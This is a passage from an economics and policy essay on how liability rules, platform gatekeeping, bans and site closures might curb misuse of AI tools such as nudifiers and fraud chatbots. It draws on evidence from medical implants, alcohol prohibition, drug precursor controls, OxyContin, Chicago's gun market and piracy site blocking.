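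This rule can backfire when buyers differ. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. No buyer can pay damages. If manufacturers are not liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys. If they are liable, damages average $3 per sale, so the price must rise to at least $13. The harmless buyers then stop buying, and the price rises to $310 because only harmful buyers remain. These still buy, so the harm is unchanged and the harmless customers have lost a product they wanted.

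The result reverses if harmful buyers care most about price, which probably varies by type of misuse. A fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars from a chatbot will tolerate a price that drives away students and small businesses. Someone who wants to make a fake nude from a photograph on impulse may give up if the service charges anything. If so, raising prices through liability would reduce casual sexual deepfakes more than organised fraud.

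Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can't tell harmful buyers from harmless ones and can't control what happens after the sale. This describes open-weight models well. But the provider of a hosted service can look at requests and refuse some, so it can respond to liability without raising the price for everyone. The case for holding the supplier liable is therefore stronger for a hosted chatbot than for a gun, provided the chatbot's safeguards distinguish harmful users from harmless ones reasonably well. If they don't, the company may refuse lawful requests too. Hay and Spier also find that when some buyers can pay damages and others can't, manufacturers sell the solvent buyers a product that is safer than it should be, to separate them from the buyers whose harm the manufacturer must cover.

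The rule also leaves open how many suppliers should pay. Hay and Spier mention the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, in which the bomber mixed fertiliser with diesel fuel in a rented truck, and ask whether the fertiliser maker, the fuel company and the truck rental firm should all be liable for the 168 deaths.

### Gatekeepers and platforms

A gatekeeper is someone who could prevent another person's wrongdoing by withholding help. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should make gatekeepers liable, using the examples of accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Payment firms, app stores and web hosts are gatekeepers for nudifiers.

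In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2025) model a platform that connects firms with users when some of the firms are harmful. If the harmful firms could pay for all the damage, the platform would not need to be liable. If they can't, making the platform cover the shortfall gives it a reason to charge firms more, which keeps harmful ones away, and to check firms so that it can find and block harmful ones. Hua and Spier conclude that the best level of platform liability depends on factors such as how well outsiders can observe the platform's efforts and whether users agree to the interaction, which a woman whose photograph someone uploads to a nudifier has not done.

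Suppose a payment firm serves 1,000 merchants, ten of which are nudifiers that each expose it to $50,000 of expected damages a year. It could cover the $500,000 by charging every merchant another $500. It could instead spend $200 checking each merchant. If the checks catch eight of the ten, the firm's total cost falls to $300,000, with $200,000 for the checks and $100,000 for the two nudifiers they miss. But if all ten are among 50 merchants that sell adult content, and the firm earns $1,000 a year from each of the 50, it can drop them all and lose only $50,000. This is its cheapest option, but it cuts off 40 lawful businesses. A gatekeeper that faces liability may therefore have little reason to distinguish lawful customers from unlawful ones.

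In *Platform Liability Rules*, Hua and Spier find that if a platform charges consumers and the victims are bystanders, more consumers join under negligence than under strict liability. Participation is the same under both rules when the platform is free. Strict liability usually restrains an activity by raising its price, but a platform that wants as many users as possible may keep its price at zero. The choice of rule might therefore affect the number of people who use a free chatbot less than Shavell's basic model implies.

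### Evidence from medical implants

The best evidence that liability makes suppliers withdraw comes from medicine. In June 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its devices began to break up inside patients. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that 1,605 patients and spouses then brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned only a few thousand dollars from these sales. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

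DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Other large suppliers did the same as similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants spread. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave lawsuits as their main reason.

Galasso and Luo used patents to measure how much this slowed the invention of new implants. They classed a type of technology as implants if at least 80% of its patents concerned them, and compared this group with other medical devices, using patent applications made between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the failure of those two products could not by itself explain the result. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap grew over time as more suppliers left.

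A general loss of confidence in implants might also have caused the fall in patenting. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but could more easily buy from foreign polymer suppliers. Patenting by the American firms fell relative to patenting by the foreign firms. Invention by the polymer suppliers did not decline, presumably because implants made up a tiny part of their sales. In 1998 Congress protected from liability those material suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting recovered about four or five years later. Galasso and Luo treat the recovery only as illustrative evidence, because other factors may have contributed to it.

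DuPont's decision is a good guide to how a large AI company might behave. A general-purpose supplier that earns very little from a risky use may drop the whole category, even if it expects to win in court. Security researchers or adult artists could then lose a tool that they use lawfully. But implant makers often had no other source for their materials, while the seller of a nudifier can switch to a free model within days. Withdrawal by a leading AI developer would therefore probably reduce the supply of misuse-capable tools by less than the 36% fall in implant patents might suggest. Patents also measure only new inventions, and existing implants and AI models can stay in use without new patents.

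Liability can encourage innovation because firms facing lawsuits can gain by inventing safer products, which in AI might mean better safeguards. Galasso and Luo describe two earlier studies that support this view. One found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. The other, their own, found fewer new medical device patents in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. But in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo find that lawsuits led device makers, including those that had not been sued, to introduce fewer new products in the affected categories. The effect did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not fall. The implant case may have been so severe because the lawsuits reached suppliers that a whole industry relied on. Much of the AI industry similarly relies on a few base models.

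### Liability for AI developers

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, subject to strict liability as blasting is. He is mainly concerned with catastrophes so large that no company could pay for them, an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that developers pay for the larger risk before a catastrophe happens. If courts applied strict liability to misuse, developers would pay for scams and deepfakes even when their safeguards were good.

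The argument for holding developers liable for misuse is strongest where the developer hosts the model and can see what the user is doing, and the user has no money to pay damages. It is weaker where other firms or hobbyists have modified the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that such modifications can undo a developer's safety work, and that the original developer can't predict them all. Heavy duties on the original developer may also lead it to restrict useful modifications. Williams and colleagues still expect that governments will need to make original developers guard against modification, because the people who modify models are too numerous and varied to regulate easily. They also want governments to be ready to regulate some of those people directly.

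*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary safe harbour for AI developers. Private bodies authorised by the government would check that developers met a heightened standard of care, and those that did would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for harm) over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, under rules meant to stop them from attracting business by being lenient. The protection would not extend to consumer-protection law, so state suits like those over Grok's safeguards could presumably continue.

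In the image generator example, a certified company would pay $50,000 for the safeguard and not be liable for the remaining $20,000 in expected damages. The result is the same as under negligence, except that the company would know the standard beforehand. Its cost disadvantage against the judgment-proof operator would shrink from $6 a customer to $4. DuPont's experience supports the idea, because the company might have stayed in the implant market if it could have avoided ten years of litigation that it was always going to win. But DuPont had no say in how Vitek designed its implants, whereas an AI developer designs its own safeguards.

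The main objection is that victims would often have nobody worth suing, since the user who harmed them may be anonymous or poor. Certified developers would also gain little from adding safeguards beyond the required standard, even cheap and effective ones. (Congress gave American gun makers broad protection from lawsuits in 2005 without requiring any such standard in return.) Certifiers might become lenient despite the rules against it, because developers choose among them. Much therefore depends on whether certifiers could raise the standard as quickly as methods of misuse improve.

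Neither proposal does much about anonymous sellers, who never expect to pay damages. Ball accepts that the state will struggle to observe small developers, and focuses on the leading firms partly because there are few of them. Ball also leaves open how a certifier should treat open-weight models.

### When the law favours open models

The law can also influence whether a developer publishes its model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation and disclosure duties unless the developer makes money from them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how such exemptions change developers' decisions.

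The game has two players, a developer with a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that can adapt it. Openness runs from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (everything published). The regulator sets a threshold, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a penalty, which represents the cost of the duties that open models escape. The two firms first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. By opening the model, the developer loses some revenue and pays for documentation and release, but it gains reputation and pays for less of the computing. The specialist can also improve the model more cheaply.

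Suppose that a closed model brings in 100, of which the developer keeps half and spends 1 on running it. It makes 49, minus any penalty. If the threshold is 0.2, plausible values for the other costs and benefits leave the developer with about 25 from opening the model just enough to comply. It will do so only if the penalty is above 24. If the threshold is 0.5, opening the model would lose about 12, so the developer stays closed and pays any penalty up to 49. Above that, it withdraws the model. (This holds the revenue split fixed, while in the full game the split changes with the rules.)

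In Qiu and colleagues' model, developers likewise comply, stay closed and pay the penalty, or leave the market. A penalty too small to change a developer's choice only costs it money. Developers of strong models are the hardest to influence because they have the most revenue to lose by opening. When the model is weak, a moderate rule can leave both the developer and the specialist better off, because the specialist's improvements create more revenue for them to share.

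The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that releasing a model is expensive. In the example, publishing everything would cost as much as the closed model brings in. Uploading weights costs far less, so real developers might publish under weaker pressure than the economic model implies. Qiu and colleagues also treat openness as generally good and leave the harm from misuse to later work.

Including that harm could reverse the policy advice. If liability for misuse falls on hosted services but not on open-weight models, some developers will have a reason to publish their models' weights, giving up control over how people use them. Developers of weaker models will probably do so first. Extending liability to open releases would remove this incentive and might lead some developers to keep new models closed, which would slow the improvement of uncensored tools.

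## Evidence from drugs, alcohol and guns

Economic theory can predict whether a law will raise prices or reduce use, but only observation can show by how much. Comparing a country before and after a ban is unreliable because other things change in the same years. Comparing places with and without a ban can also mislead, because places that pass strict laws often differed from the rest beforehand. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which an event that researchers did not arrange suddenly changes conditions for one group but not for a similar group. If the two groups had been following the same trend, the gap that opens between them measures the effect of the event. Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants used this method, with other medical devices as the comparison group.

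Chicago's 1982 handgun ban shows why a ban's effect should be judged against trends in places without one. Nobody records how many households own guns, so *Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) used the share of suicides that involve a gun, which closely follows survey estimates of gun ownership. Between 1979–82 and 1983–87, this share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County, which Chicago dominates. It fell further in places without a ban, by 8.8 points in the surrounding counties and 6.0 in the rest of Illinois. Cook and colleagues concluded that the ban had not reduced gun ownership.

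### Alcohol

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Illegal sellers kept no public accounts, so Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated drinking from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. It barely changed when the ban ended and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level.

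Prohibition had a much larger effect in its first year or two than it did later, probably because illegal suppliers needed time to organise. The steep fall in undressing requests to Grok could also be partly temporary, since researchers measured it within three months of xAI's restrictions. It is less clear why drinking stayed flat after repeal. The ban may no longer have been reducing it much, or the Depression may have kept people from spending more on alcohol.

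The main weakness of this evidence is that Prohibition covered the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) later concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and might even have increased it. Miron's possible explanations include drinkers who cared little about price, the appeal of forbidden things, and illegal suppliers who saved money by evading taxes and regulations.

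Some states banned alcohol before national Prohibition began in 1920, and their bans are a better test of prohibition's effects. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that these state bans had little effect on deaths from cirrhosis. Because cirrhosis develops over years of heavy drinking, those deaths may not reflect a fall in lighter drinking. Residents of a dry state could also buy alcohol across the border, and a state ban on an online tool would be even easier to get around.

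### Cutting off the ingredients of methamphetamine

Makers of methamphetamine usually start from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, both ingredients of cold medicines. Producing these chemicals takes a large industrial plant, so governments can try to control the drug by controlling its ingredients. In mid-1995 US authorities closed a company that was diverting such chemicals to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by half, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%. They found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

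Use of marijuana, cocaine and heroin among arrestees did not change, so a general shift in drug-taking probably does not explain the effects. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment and arrests nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. A federal rule on ephedrine products also took effect in 1995, and other researchers credit it with falls of similar size, so it is uncertain how much each contributed.

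After methamphetamine producers turned to ordinary cold medicines, 35 states limited the sale of these medicines between 2004 and 2006, and most also made buyers show identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) uses the different timing of these laws to compare states that had acted with states that had not yet done so. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. Yet the price, adjusted for purity, did not rise, and neither positive drug tests nor drug arrests changed. Users were apparently getting methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico rose at about that time.

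A later study by Freylejer and Orr did find higher prices, by 30–35% near the Mexican border and 40–55% in the places farthest from it. They estimated that extra imports had offset 62–83% of the price rise that would otherwise have happened. The two studies differ on price, but in both a larger supplier made up for much of what the small laboratories had produced.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls on drug ingredients and judged 14 of the controls effective. Most of the failures were rules on chemicals that producers were not using, rules that reached only small operations, or rules that suppliers avoided by finding new sources or routes. The measured effects varied, and in seven of the studies other events at the time could well have affected the results.

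| Control | Drug | Measured change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 US rules on bulk chemicals | Heroin | Price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2–5 years |
| 1989 US rules on bulk chemicals | Cocaine | Price up 36%, purity down 4% | 1–2 years |
| 1995 closure of a US supplier | Methamphetamine | Price tripled, hospital admissions down 50% | 4 months for price, about 18 for admissions |
| 2004–06 state limits on cold medicine | Methamphetamine | Laboratories down 36%, no change in use | No effect on use to measure |
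| 2006 US rule on sodium permanganate | Cocaine | Price up 100%, past-year use down 32% | Little recovery after 5–8 years |

The 2006 rule covered a chemical that cocaine producers could substitute for one already controlled. American exports of the chemical had surged shortly before the rule. The rule's apparent success is the best evidence that banning an ingredient can have a lasting effect. But *Analysis of the UK Government’s 10-Year Drugs Strategy* describes the 1989 and 2006 effects on cocaine as temporary and their causes as unclear, because other efforts did not work as well.

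Controls can also change who supplies a market. The Czech Republic restricted methamphetamine ingredients in 2009. In *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, Petruželka and Barták (2020) found that arrests and poisonings did not fall afterwards, but organised crime took a growing role in a trade that small producers had dominated. If something similar happened with AI, a crackdown on hobbyists would leave more of the market to professional sellers.

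The base model is the nearest AI equivalent of ephedrine, since every nudifier or criminal chatbot needs one. But a model, unlike a drug ingredient, is not used up when someone runs it, so stopping the release of new open-weight models would not cause the kind of shortage that tripled the price of methamphetamine.

### A safeguard that sent users to heroin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that turned gummy when crushed. The drug stayed on sale at the same price, so the change was a safeguard rather than a ban. That makes it a closer parallel to adding filters to a chatbot than most drug policies are.

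In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) found that oxycodone shipments stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began climbing in September. The heroin death rate roughly quadrupled over the following four years. None of the seven other opioids that federal authorities track showed a similar drop in trend at that time, so a wider crackdown on painkillers is unlikely to be the cause. Evans and colleagues also judged that neither prescription monitoring nor the spread of fentanyl could explain so abrupt a change in 2010.

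They then sorted the states into four groups by oxycodone use and heroin deaths before the change. Heroin deaths rose in every group, but most where both had been high. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used a different measure, each state's rate of OxyContin misuse before 2010, and also found that heroin deaths rose more where misuse had been more common.

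Deaths from other opioids stopped rising, but Evans and colleagues found no fall in the total. An extra heroin death offset each death that the new pill prevented, so d × r in the net-harm test was about 1. This could happen even if most people who misused the pills did not switch to heroin. If a quarter of them switched, and heroin was four times as likely to kill them, the number of deaths would be the same.

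The finding also covers only the first few years and mostly concerns people already misusing opioids. A pill that is hard to crush may keep some people from starting to misuse them, a benefit that would take longer to appear. But Alpert and colleagues suggest that some users later moved on to even more dangerous synthetic drugs.

The most useful result for AI tools is that a safeguard did the least good in states where a dangerous substitute was already close at hand. If Grok refuses a request, the user can find a nudifier through an ordinary web search, so substitutes are easy to get almost everywhere. Unlike heroin, though, the substitute is not necessarily more harmful than the original.

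### Arrests and street prices

Closing a chemical supplier is an unusually sharp shock, while most enforcement consists of arrests and seizures spread over many years. Pollack and Reuter, who found little sign that such efforts raise prices, warn that the studies are few, use very different measures and have serious conceptual problems. IDPC's *Une preuve de plus sur l'inefficacité des interventions de réduction de l'offre* (2014), a commentary from a network of drug-policy groups, notes that researchers have had few sudden, externally caused changes in enforcement with which to measure its effect. The evidence is therefore too thin to rule out a moderate effect.

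The long-run trend still fits poorly with the idea that more punishment raises prices. Caulkins and Reuter report that during the build-up in American drug enforcement, a dealer's risk of prison rose at least fivefold, yet cocaine and heroin prices fell substantially. *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, by Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, suggests that violence may help to explain this. Some dealers gain an advantage by threatening rivals, which raises the rivals' costs, so removing the violent dealers could make the trade cheaper for everyone else. Sellers of AI tools rarely compete this way. A simpler explanation is that new dealers quickly replace those in prison, and the same probably happens with anonymous websites that sell AI tools.

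Even the largest supply shocks can have disputed causes. When heroin suddenly became scarce in Australia around 2000, public health improved for a time. Dobkin and colleagues attribute the shortage to the Taliban's suppression of poppy farming, while The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* credits Australian law enforcement, helped by the country's geography.

### Fentanyl and the iron law

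The iron law of prohibition predicts that a ban will favour strong products over weak ones, and American alcohol prices during Prohibition fit this prediction well. Thornton's paper for the Cato Institute uses figures from the economist Irving Fisher, who had cited them as proof that Prohibition was working. Beer prices rose by more than 700% and spirits prices by only 270%, so beer became more than twice as expensive relative to spirits. Thornton says people drank more spirits than before the ban.

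Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, looks like an even more extreme example of the iron law, which predicts that sellers will look for less bulky products. According to *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, fentanyl entered the heroin supply in 2012 or 2013, and it and its chemical relatives are 30 to 10,000 times as potent as heroin. At the bottom of that range, a smuggler could replace 30 kilograms of heroin with one.

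However, heroin had been illegal in the United States for almost 90 years by then, so the ban alone cannot explain the timing. Midgette and Reuter (2024) point out that synthetic drugs are cheap and hard to detect, and can be made from many alternative chemicals. Fentanyl needs no poppy fields, so sellers might have adopted it to save money even if no one had been searching for smuggled drugs. The people who turned to heroin after 2010 also gave sellers a larger market. Because fentanyl is both cheaper and more compact than heroin, it is nearly impossible to tell from the data whether sellers adopted it to save money or to avoid detection.

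Fentanyl's spread also differs from the usual account of the iron law, in which buyers choose the stronger product because it has become better value. Dealers often mixed fentanyl into heroin without telling anyone. According to testimony to the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025), the strength and contents of illegal opioids vary without the buyer's knowledge, unlike those of alcohol and cigarettes. This hidden variation in quality, which Thornton expected, did more damage than high average strength would have done alone.

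Methamphetamine gives a clearer reason for doubt. When the authorities cut off its ingredients in 1995, purity collapsed because dealers diluted the drug to stretch a scarce supply. A public health researcher told the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) that methamphetamine in the United States is now more than 90% pure. Federal sentencing guidelines punish pure methamphetamine more harshly than a mixture of the same weight, which should favour weaker drugs. Purity rose anyway, which suggests that cheap production mattered more than the sentencing rules.

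### Chicago's underground gun market

Cook and colleagues found that handguns in Chicago were expensive and hard to find for people who could not buy them legally. Sudhir Venkatesh, who did their fieldwork, interviewed several hundred residents of two poor neighbourhoods, including gang members, thieves and gun brokers. Young gun owners outside the gangs had paid $250 to $400 for their weapons, often low-quality pistols that sold legally online for $50 to $100. One of them had paid $50 for ten bullets, enough to buy a box of 500 legally.

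Buyers usually needed a broker, who charged $30 to $50 a sale, and even the brokers said 30–40% of their attempted deals fell through. Of 17 regular thieves, only one could find a gun in less than a week. Interviews with people under arrest in 22 cities had similar results. Among those who had never owned a gun but might want one, about 70% in Chicago and 60% elsewhere thought it would take at least a week to get one. These people were not a representative sample, and criminals may misreport, but the prices in the two sets of interviews roughly agreed.

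The explanation was that the market was both illegal and thin, with few buyers and sellers. The two neighbourhoods had at most about 1,400 gun sales a year, compared with at least 200,000 cocaine sales. A gun lasts for years, so its owner rarely needs another. Sellers in a thin legal market can advertise to find customers, but illegal gun sellers must rely on word of mouth, and any stranger who asks for a gun may be a police officer or a robber.

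Drug gangs already knew most of the likely customers but largely stayed out of the gun trade. When the police caught a current or former gang member with a gun, they often put pressure on the whole gang, which threatened its much larger income from drugs. Payment firms and app stores have a similar reason to drop nudifiers.

Most of the frictions probably came from Chicago's low rate of gun ownership and its intensive policing of guns, which both predated the ban. Gun scarcity also seems to have affected crime. In the 200 largest American counties, when household gun ownership fell by one percentage point, the share of murders committed with a gun fell by about 0.16 points. For robberies, the share fell by only 0.04 points, which could have been due to chance. These figures don't prove that lower ownership was the cause, since other changes in the same counties could have affected both ownership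 and gun use in crime.

Nudifiers have tens of millions of visitors, sell to strangers and advertise on social media, so their market is not thin. Search engines and app stores would have to make them much harder to find before customers faced anything like a week's wait. Expensive tools for skilled hackers are closer to the Chicago case, because the few buyers have to know whom to trust.

Gun quality mattered less in Chicago than one might expect. Sellers discouraged buyers from test-firing guns, and fewer than one in ten of the young people outside gangs had ever learned to use one. Many wanted a gun for status or to frighten others, and a broken gun could serve those purposes just as well. A crude fake nude can likewise humiliate the person it shows, so a ban that only lowers the quality of nudifiers may prevent less harm than the drop in quality suggests.

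### Laws aimed at gun makers

From 1994 to 2004, federal law banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons and of magazines that held more than ten rounds. People could still keep and resell those they already owned, and manufacturers could sell similar guns without certain military-style features. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated the law for the Justice Department, compared the banned weapons with other guns that police had recovered. The banned weapons' share of gun crime fell by 17–72% in the places he studied, but they had accounted for only about 2–8% of gun crime before the ban, and criminals could use other guns instead. Large magazines did not become noticeably rarer in crime while the existing stock lasted, and importers added millions made abroad before the ban. Koper judged that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small, and perhaps too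 small to measure.

A ban on new open-weight models would likewise leave existing copies in circulation. And if a law defines a forbidden AI tool by a list of features, sellers can remove those features and keep the function.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes others commit with their products. One exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on the sale or marketing of guns. Mexico tried to use it, arguing that American manufacturers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025. It held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted those sales, and that knowing some dealers would break the law was not enough.

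The 2005 law took effect nationwide at once, so it offers no simple natural experiment on how liability changes gun design. The reasoning in the Mexican case may matter more for AI. A hosted AI service carries out each harmful request itself, and a court might see that as much closer to active help than selling guns to a dealer.

The Supreme Court's other gun ruling of 2025 concerned kits for assembling an untraceable gun at home. Sellers had treated the kits as parts and sold them without the serial numbers and background checks required for finished guns. Police sent about 1,600 untraceable guns to federal authorities for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In March 2025 the Court voted 7–2 to uphold a federal rule that treats at least some of these kits as firearms. A law on AI could similarly cover a package that needs only a little work to become a nudifier, such as an image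 model bundled with the right add-on file and instructions. But such a rule mainly affects businesses that sell kits. It does much less to stop someone who prints gun parts at home from a free design, who is the closest counterpart to a person running a downloaded model.

### Continuing supply and addiction

Drug markets depend on a steady supply, so an interruption affects existing users within weeks. A ban on downloads works much more slowly because people keep the copies they have. Suppose 100 people have a copy of an uncensored model, a fifth of the remaining users lose interest each year, and nobody new can get one. There would be 80 users after one year and about 51 after three. In practice, some users would pass their copies on, which would slow the decline further. A study measuring the effect after 18 months, which was long enough for methamphetamine to disappear and return, could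 easily miss most of it.

Addiction also limits how far the drug evidence applies. Someone dependent on opioids may feel ill without them and will go to great lengths to find a substitute. A teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate has no such dependence, so the diversion ratio for casual users of nudifiers should be lower than the OxyContin results suggest. But switching is also easier, since finding another website takes a few minutes and doesn't require meeting a dealer. Dobkin and colleagues add that moderate restrictions on a drug may mainly affect its least addicted users, and restrictions on nudifiers may likewise mainly affect people with only a passing interest in fake nudes.

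Fraudsters and professional hackers earn their living with these tools, so replacing any they lose is worth their time, even though they are not addicted. They have more in common with methamphetamine producers, who moved from bulk chemicals to tablets and then to cold medicines as each new rule closed off a source.

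## Evidence from piracy, online drug markets and attack-for-hire sites

Websites that offered pirated films, illegal drugs or cyberattacks are the closest precedents for hosted AI tools, because they too served strangers online and could reopen quickly. The owner of a seized website may need only a new address, while a methamphetamine producer who loses a chemical supplier has to find another. These websites also left better records than street dealers do, in their visits, customer reviews and logged attacks. Most of the studies cover only a few months after each closure, so they measure the speed of recovery better than the long-run effect.

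### Closing one large piracy site

In January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload, a file-storage site that people used mainly to share pirated films. It held 25 million gigabytes of data and accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic. In the month before the closure, about 17% of Spanish internet users visited Megaupload or its sister streaming site, compared with less than 2% of American users. Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, used such differences between countries as a natural experiment, reasoning that if the closure led people to pay for films, sales should have risen most where the site had been most popular.

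Danaher and Smith compared digital purchases and rentals from three large studios across 12 countries. For each extra percentage point of a country's internet users who had visited Megaupload, sales after the site closed were 2.5–3.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. They estimate that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5% over the next 18 weeks. A seasonal pattern is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same comparison a year later showed no such difference.

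About 24 million people in the 12 countries had used the site in the month before it closed, but the studios gained only about 54,000–66,000 sales and rentals a week, or roughly one for every 400 former visitors. Other studios and DVD sellers may also have gained. Danaher and Smith had data on legal sales but not on piracy, so they could not tell whether the other visitors stopped pirating or moved to another site.

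*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) uses a record of every web page that 20,000 people visited during 2011 to study where pirates went after German police closed kino.to on 8 June of that year. The site had been receiving 79% of visits to illegal streaming sites in Germany. The paper compares 5,000 Germans with 15,000 people in France, Italy and Britain, where almost nobody used kino.to. Relative to those countries, German visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5% over the rest of the year. The Germans did not noticeably increase their use of legal services, but subscription streaming hardly existed in Europe at the time.

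After kino.to closed, its users' visits to pirate sites fell by about 27%. If they had replaced none of their kino.to visits, the fall should have been about 79%, so they seem to have replaced around two-thirds of them, a diversion ratio of about 0.66. This estimate is rough because the 27% describes the average user and the 79% describes total visits. *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, an earlier paper by Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert on the same closure, describes the fall in piracy as short-lived.

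The closure also seems to have attracted new pirates. Germans who had never used kino.to but clicked on a news story about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. Most of this increase came from people who read stories that named other pirate sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Nearly half of the stories mentioned alternatives. People who click on such stories may already be curious about piracy, so some might have started anyway. Even so, police and journalists who announce the closure of a nudifier would do well not to name its competitors.

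Six of kino.to's managers went to prison, for up to four and a half years, but this did not keep others out of the business. Over the next six months, a former rival, a new site called kinoX.to and a group of 17 smaller sites each had about a third of the market. The authorities would have had to close many sites to have the same effect again. MrDeepFakes, which dominated the sharing of sexual deepfakes until it closed in 2025, held a position similar to kino.to's.

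The two cases probably differ because of what each site contained. Megaupload stored the films themselves, so its closure broke links all over the web, and anyone who wanted to rebuild the collection had to upload it again. Kino.to offered about 1.3 million links to films that sat mostly on other companies' servers, and a competitor could easily copy such a list. The Megaupload case also frightened other suppliers. Aguiar and colleagues note that within days two rival storage sites, Filesonic and Fileserve, stopped letting people download files that others had uploaded.

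A nudifier that runs on a free image model is more like kino.to than Megaupload, because the most valuable part of the service is available elsewhere. Removing the model from a download site would not reproduce the Megaupload result either, because anyone with a copy can upload it again in minutes.

### Blocking one site or many

British courts instead ordered the largest internet providers, which served 98% of the market, to block their customers' access to certain pirate sites. The sites and their films stayed online for the rest of the world. Customers could also get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

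*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares heavy and light users of blocked sites over the three months before and after each of three rounds of blocking. The data for the 2014 round cover 24,620 individuals, but the data for the earlier rounds are only averages for ten groups of users. Visits to the blocked sites fell by 80% or more each time. Other effects depended on how many sites the courts had blocked.

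| Date | Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Up | No lasting change |
| November 2013 | 19 | Down for file-storage sites, no fall for file-sharing (torrent) sites | Up 8% |
| November 2014 | 53 | Down | Up 7–12% |

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the trouble of finding a replacement. Someone who loses a favourite site usually knows another, but if most familiar sites vanish together, the user has to find a new one, learn how it works and risk downloading a virus. As an invented example, suppose there are 60 pirate sites and each user knows three, chosen at random. Blocking one site leaves every user with an alternative, blocking 19 leaves about 3% with none, and blocking 53 leaves about 68% with none. Real users mostly know the popular sites, so blocking the 19 most popular would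 leave many more than 3% with none.

The 2013 results count against the idea that a large round of blocking works by making people afraid of the law. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but visits fell at unblocked storage sites and not at unblocked torrent sites. Some of the blocked sites had linked to films on the storage sites, so blocking them made those films harder to find without affecting torrents.

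The comparison between the three rounds is weakened by changes other than the number of blocked sites. Netflix launched in Britain in January 2012, only four months before the block on The Pirate Bay. By 2014 it was much better known, so blocked pirates had an easier legal option, which may explain some of the improvement. The size of the fall in piracy is also uncertain, because heavy users had already begun to cut back before the 2014 block, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about it.

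The research centre behind this work receives money from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios. Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guarantees the right to publish results whatever the studios think of them. The finding that the 2012 block did not increase legal viewing is some evidence for this, since the studios are unlikely to have welcomed it.

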